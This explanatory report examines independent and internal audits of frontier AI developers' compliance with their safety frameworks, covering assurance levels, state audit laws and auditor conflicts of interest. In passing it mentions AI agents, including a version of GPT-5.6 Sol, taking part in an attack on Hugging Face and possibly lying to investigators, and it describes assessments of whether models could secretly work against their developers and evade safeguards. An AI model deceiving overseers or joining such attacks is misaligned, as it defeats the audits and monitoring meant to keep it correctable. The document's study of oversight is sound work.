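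Criticism from scorecards is still useful under new laws. SB 53, for example, does not penalize a company for having a weak framework. Scorecards can't impose penalties either, but their graders can say publicly that a framework is inadequate even when the company has followed it fully.

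## Independent audits of developers' compliance

People who grade developers from public documents can see what a company has promised but usually can't tell whether it kept the promise. An outside auditor can read a company's internal records, question its staff and inspect its systems. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and California has passed laws on who may conduct them.

### From a promise to a finding

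Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework that classifiers will screen conversations with its best model for help with biological weapons. An auditor can't test that commitment because it doesn't specify whether conversations with staff and contractors are included or whether the classifiers may ever be turned off. The auditor therefore rewrites it as a criterion that records could disprove, such as "From January to December, the classifiers ran on every conversation with the model, regardless of who was using it, except where a named manager had approved an exemption in writing."

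The auditor then gathers evidence. Documents show how the company meant the system to work and which exemptions it granted. In interviews, employees can explain how they set up a new way to access the model and whether anybody has to check the classifiers first. Logs show what happened in practice.

A random sample of logs can easily miss a gap in classifier coverage. If the classifiers were off for 1 exchange in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 would miss the problem about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). An auditor would do better to ask for a list of every route by which people reach the model, then test each route with a harmless message that should trigger the classifiers. This works only if the list is complete, so the auditor also has to check it against network and billing records.

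Deciding what counts as a breach takes judgement, because a 40-minute outage that engineers noticed and fixed is different from a gap of several months. The auditor can limit arguments by setting the rule in advance, for example that any gap longer than a day is a material breach and any shorter gap a minor deviation. An agreed criterion would also have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics interpreted the same sentence of OpenAI's framework differently.

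The final report should give the criterion, the evidence, the result and anything the auditor could not check. Brundage and colleagues add that it should state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that a conclusion should lapse automatically when one of its conditions fails. In this example, opening a new route to the model would void the finding until somebody tested it.

The example resembles a real case in which Anthropic failed to run its bioweapon classifiers on contractors' chats. An auditor whose criterion covered "every exchange" could have found the gap, while one whose criterion covered only customers could have reported full compliance.

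A clean audit result would show that the developer did what it promised (adherence), but not that the promise is enough to keep the risk acceptable (adequacy). For example, a developer that promised to run classifiers could run them all year and still miss a fifth of dangerous requests.

### Choices in a compliance review

GovAI's study *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* finds that outside reviews can make companies more likely to follow their safety frameworks and can reassure people inside and outside those companies. The reviews also cost money, create security risks and may damage a company's reputation. The study examines six choices: who conducts the review, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each, it suggests a minimalist, a more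 ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

A company can do more on some of these choices than on others. For example, if it gives a reviewer full access but publishes only one sentence about the review, its board may learn a great deal while the public learns almost nothing. Timing matters as much, because a reviewer who finishes before release can give the company a reason to delay, while one who starts six months after release can only recommend fixes.

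Damage to reputation is a particular problem for voluntary reviews, because a company that invites a reviewer and discloses a breach may look worse than a competitor that never checked. A law requiring reviews of every large developer would reduce this disadvantage.

### Breaches that Anthropic found in its own work

In October 2024, Anthropic published the results of an internal look at its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It listed four shortfalls.

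- It completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Evaluations in one area were not explicitly designed to provide the policy's sixfold buffer, which was meant to leave room for models to grow.

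Anthropic judged that all four problems posed minimal risk. The missed deadline is the easiest to detect and probably the least important. Anthropic used the extra days to improve its elicitation, so meeting the deadline might have produced a worse test. The missing techniques matter more, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. An auditor who checked only whether the evaluations took place on time would have reported the missed deadline but not the missing techniques.

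Anthropic responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval to six months. It also revised the policy's wording on the replaced tests and the buffer, and began tracking gaps in elicitation. Each of these changes is defensible, but a company that writes its own standard can often resolve a breach by changing the standard. An auditor should therefore report separately whether the company improved its practice and whether it relaxed the rule.

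In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewer would check whether the company had followed its main procedural commitments, not whether the outcomes were safe. As of May 2026, the log of policy changes on Anthropic's website contained no findings from such a review.

Some reviews have examined the substance of developers' evidence. METR's review of the evidence on automated research for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A reviewer who checked only procedure could have confirmed that the survey took place without noticing this.

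In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that gives employees more ways to report possible violations, including informal inquiries. Employees' reports can help an auditor find problems that nobody wrote down. In April Anthropic authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that a company "passed" after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much checking an audit involved.

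| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited, as in the best current practice | Much of what the company says | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Less of what the company says | Whether claims about the system and the wider company hold up |
| AAL-3 | Enough to examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same, with more confidence, though deception remains possible |
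| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deliberate concealment | Nothing that could hide a material deception | That the company has not materially deceived the auditor |

The paper recommends that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In the classifier example, an auditor at AAL-1 might test the public version and ask the company about other uses. An auditor at AAL-2 could examine internal settings and exemptions, and would be much more likely to find the contractors.

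Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, for example, an auditor who wanted to rule out deception about the classifiers would have to establish that no unlisted copy of the model was running anywhere. That would mean accounting for the company's computing hardware and knowing that its logs were complete and unaltered, without creating a new way for trade secrets or model weights to leak. The paper calls for research on ways to do this and early trials at the leading companies. In the meantime, auditors could agree to view sensitive files only on the company's premises, or use AI to summarise material that the company won't share directly.

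An assurance level describes how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion. Even a high level doesn't show that a developer is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that it had followed a weak policy. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess developers against regulations and industry best practices as well as their own policies.

The proposed audits are meant to avoid box-ticking. Auditors would follow a standard process and report format but choose their own tests and measures, instead of just confirming the company's. They could widen the audit when they found something unexpected, and would protect their criteria from gaming by companies. This makes it harder for a company to prepare only for the items on a list. It also makes results less repeatable, because two good auditors might pursue different leads. Somebody therefore has to check the quality of the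 auditors' judgement.

### Auditors inside the company

In addition to visits from outside auditors, a company can employ its own auditors to check its controls all year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work. Internal auditors examine how a company governs itself and manages risk, and they report directly to the board, which makes it harder for managers to suppress their findings. Listed companies and banks commonly have internal auditors. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, but lets them choose how to organise it.

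The paper distinguishes three subjects for an audit. The first is the model, for example whether a bioweapons test reflects what the model can do. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring. The third is governance, including who may approve a release and who can override an objection. Findings about a model are the most expensive to produce and go out of date fastest, while findings about governance last longest and disrupt development least.

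The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for auditing systems, because the missing filters at Anthropic and the poorly isolated tests at OpenAI were failures in the setup around the model. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered compliance with safety frameworks or company-wide governance.

Annual audits are too infrequent for some subjects. The paper puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would fall between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies. For example, a company might run continuous automated checks on its classifiers and review its safety committee's powers once a year.

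Internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and their independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving firm led by its founder. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, where an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. The executive can see material too sensitive to share widely, while the specialists add expertise and some distance from the company. But reporting to the board offers auditors limited protection if the board itself wants a quick release.

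### Audit rules in Illinois, California and Washington

Illinois' SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. As in California, the law has developers write their own safety frameworks. Developers therefore supply much of the standard that auditors will use, and the audits will mainly judge whether they followed their frameworks.

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state will designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the state decides which applicants qualify. The law does not require developers to hire these organisations.

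AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. According to Mondaq, only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by the law from January 1, 2029. These audits mainly concern compliance, because they examine the internal controls a company needs to follow state law. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work. Their reports must describe the audit's scope, results, limitations and corrective measures, and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

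Lawmakers removed stronger provisions from SB 813 before it passed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one early version would have had courts in injury lawsuits presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. A later version, described by the California State Assembly, called for minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards". Under the signed law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. This makes a lenient certificate less valuable, but gives developers less reason to seek an audit.

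In California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated September 18, 2026, Newsom moved the deadline for the designation rules from January 2028 to May 1, 2027, and set a December 1, 2027 deadline for the register. He also asked for advice on placing auditors inside developers' laboratories and requiring independent verification of their safety documents.

The advice was delivered in November, after consultation with four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces the main recommendations. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testing would be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed auditors would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency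 shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An auditor could therefore fail a company that had fully followed its own framework. The proposals need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement, as quoted by CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, did not mention audits.

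Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Arrangement | Is an audit compulsory? | Who sets the standard | What the auditor mainly judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The law and the developer's framework | Adherence |
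| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | State law for compliance audits; designated auditors propose methods for assessing risk | Adherence in compliance audits; designated auditors can also assess risk |
| California's November 2026 proposals | It would be | The state | Whether the developer meets the state's safety standards |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | Largely the companies | The company's safety controls |

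OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro reports that the organisations can use some of the resources available to OpenAI's own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

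Much of this work examines whether safeguards are adequate, including whether they would catch a deceptive model. This is more demanding than checking whether OpenAI installed the safeguards it had promised. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and the announcement did not specify any result that would stop a training run or a release.

### Why a paid auditor might be lenient

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competition among auditors will reward speed and low cost over safety, as it did among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to grade them. If an agency refused to give a bundle the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but a strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years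 later and never threatened the firms' survival.

He expects the same of AI auditors, and thinks customers may not correct the problem. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they would suffer in a fire, but a customer buying access to an AI model may prefer fewer restrictions, since other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

A rough calculation shows how large the incentive could be. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report would create a 50% chance of losing the client, its expected cost is

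0.5 × $2 million × 5 = $5 million.

Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a $745,000 fine. If a lenient AI auditor had a 10% chance of a fine that size, the expected cost would be only $74,500. The fine would have to reach $50 million for the expected cost to match the cost of honesty. Small fines would therefore do little to deter leniency, though auditors may still be honest because professional pride and fear of a scandal also influence them.

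SB 813 bars auditors from accepting payment that depends on the result, but lets developers pay them at market rates. The ban rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor next year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reports.

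Auditors can also depend on a developer for their tools. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied. There is no evidence that OpenAI's support softened the report, but the investigators could hardly have read all the agents' messages in six days without the credits and the model.

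### Licences, inspectors and assigned auditors

Accreditation is the simplest reply to Scholl. If a regulator can revoke an auditor's licence, leniency towards one client puts the fees from every client at risk. An auditor with $30 million in yearly income would lose $150 million over five years without its licence, so even a 10% chance of losing it would outweigh the $5 million in the earlier example. California's experts recommended licences of this kind. The threat has to be believable, though. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and a regulator with three qualified AI auditors might hesitate to close one for the same reason.

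Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. It could repeat part of an audit and compare the results. It would need its own experts and the same access to secret material as the auditors, which developers may be reluctant to give to another organisation.

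Another approach is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. According to CalMatters, California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. Scholl doubts that this can be combined with a competitive market, because auditors who receive clients at random have less reason to develop better tests. That is a fair criticism of proposals that rely on competition to improve tests, but a state could fund research separately or assign more work to auditors whose findings held up.

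An experiment on pollution audits provides good evidence for assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI auditors face much the same conflict of interest, but repeat checks will be harder because they will rarely have a measurement as clear as the amount of smoke from a chimney.

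The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single central body to provide accreditation, funding and independence. TNW reports that the EU already has a panel of 60 independent experts, which can trigger the European Commission's investigative powers by alerting it to a model that poses a concrete risk. The panel's members don't need a developer to hire them again, though the panel does not replace routine audits.

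None of these arrangements increases the small number of qualified people. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to implement SB 53, lists 18 writers and advisers. By the time it appeared, one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives developers' safety reports. Such moves spread expertise, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it. Under AB 1405, someone who was responsible for a subject at a developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions.

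A poor test can mislead even an independent auditor, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that reliable evaluations remain very difficult to build.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has already tried to regulate algorithms through compulsory audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

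impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group.

If an audit finds that a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish this result and still comply, although it might help someone sue under discrimination law.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to job applicants from 13 (3.3%).

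Only 18 of the 391 employers published audits, but the other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies. If only 40 of the 391 used such a tool, 18 published audits would mean 45% compliance. Outsiders could not tell whether an employer without a published audit was exempt or had ignored the law, a problem the researchers called "null compliance".

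A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department that enforces the law had the same difficulty. The department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but a rejected applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

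Frontier developers should be easier to find, because there are few of them and their revenue and training compute help determine who is covered. It is more likely to be unclear how the rules apply inside the company, such as whether a test with hundreds of agents counts as internal deployment or whether a contractor counts as a user. An auditor who lets the developer answer those questions alone could miss a violation as easily as New York's inspectors did.
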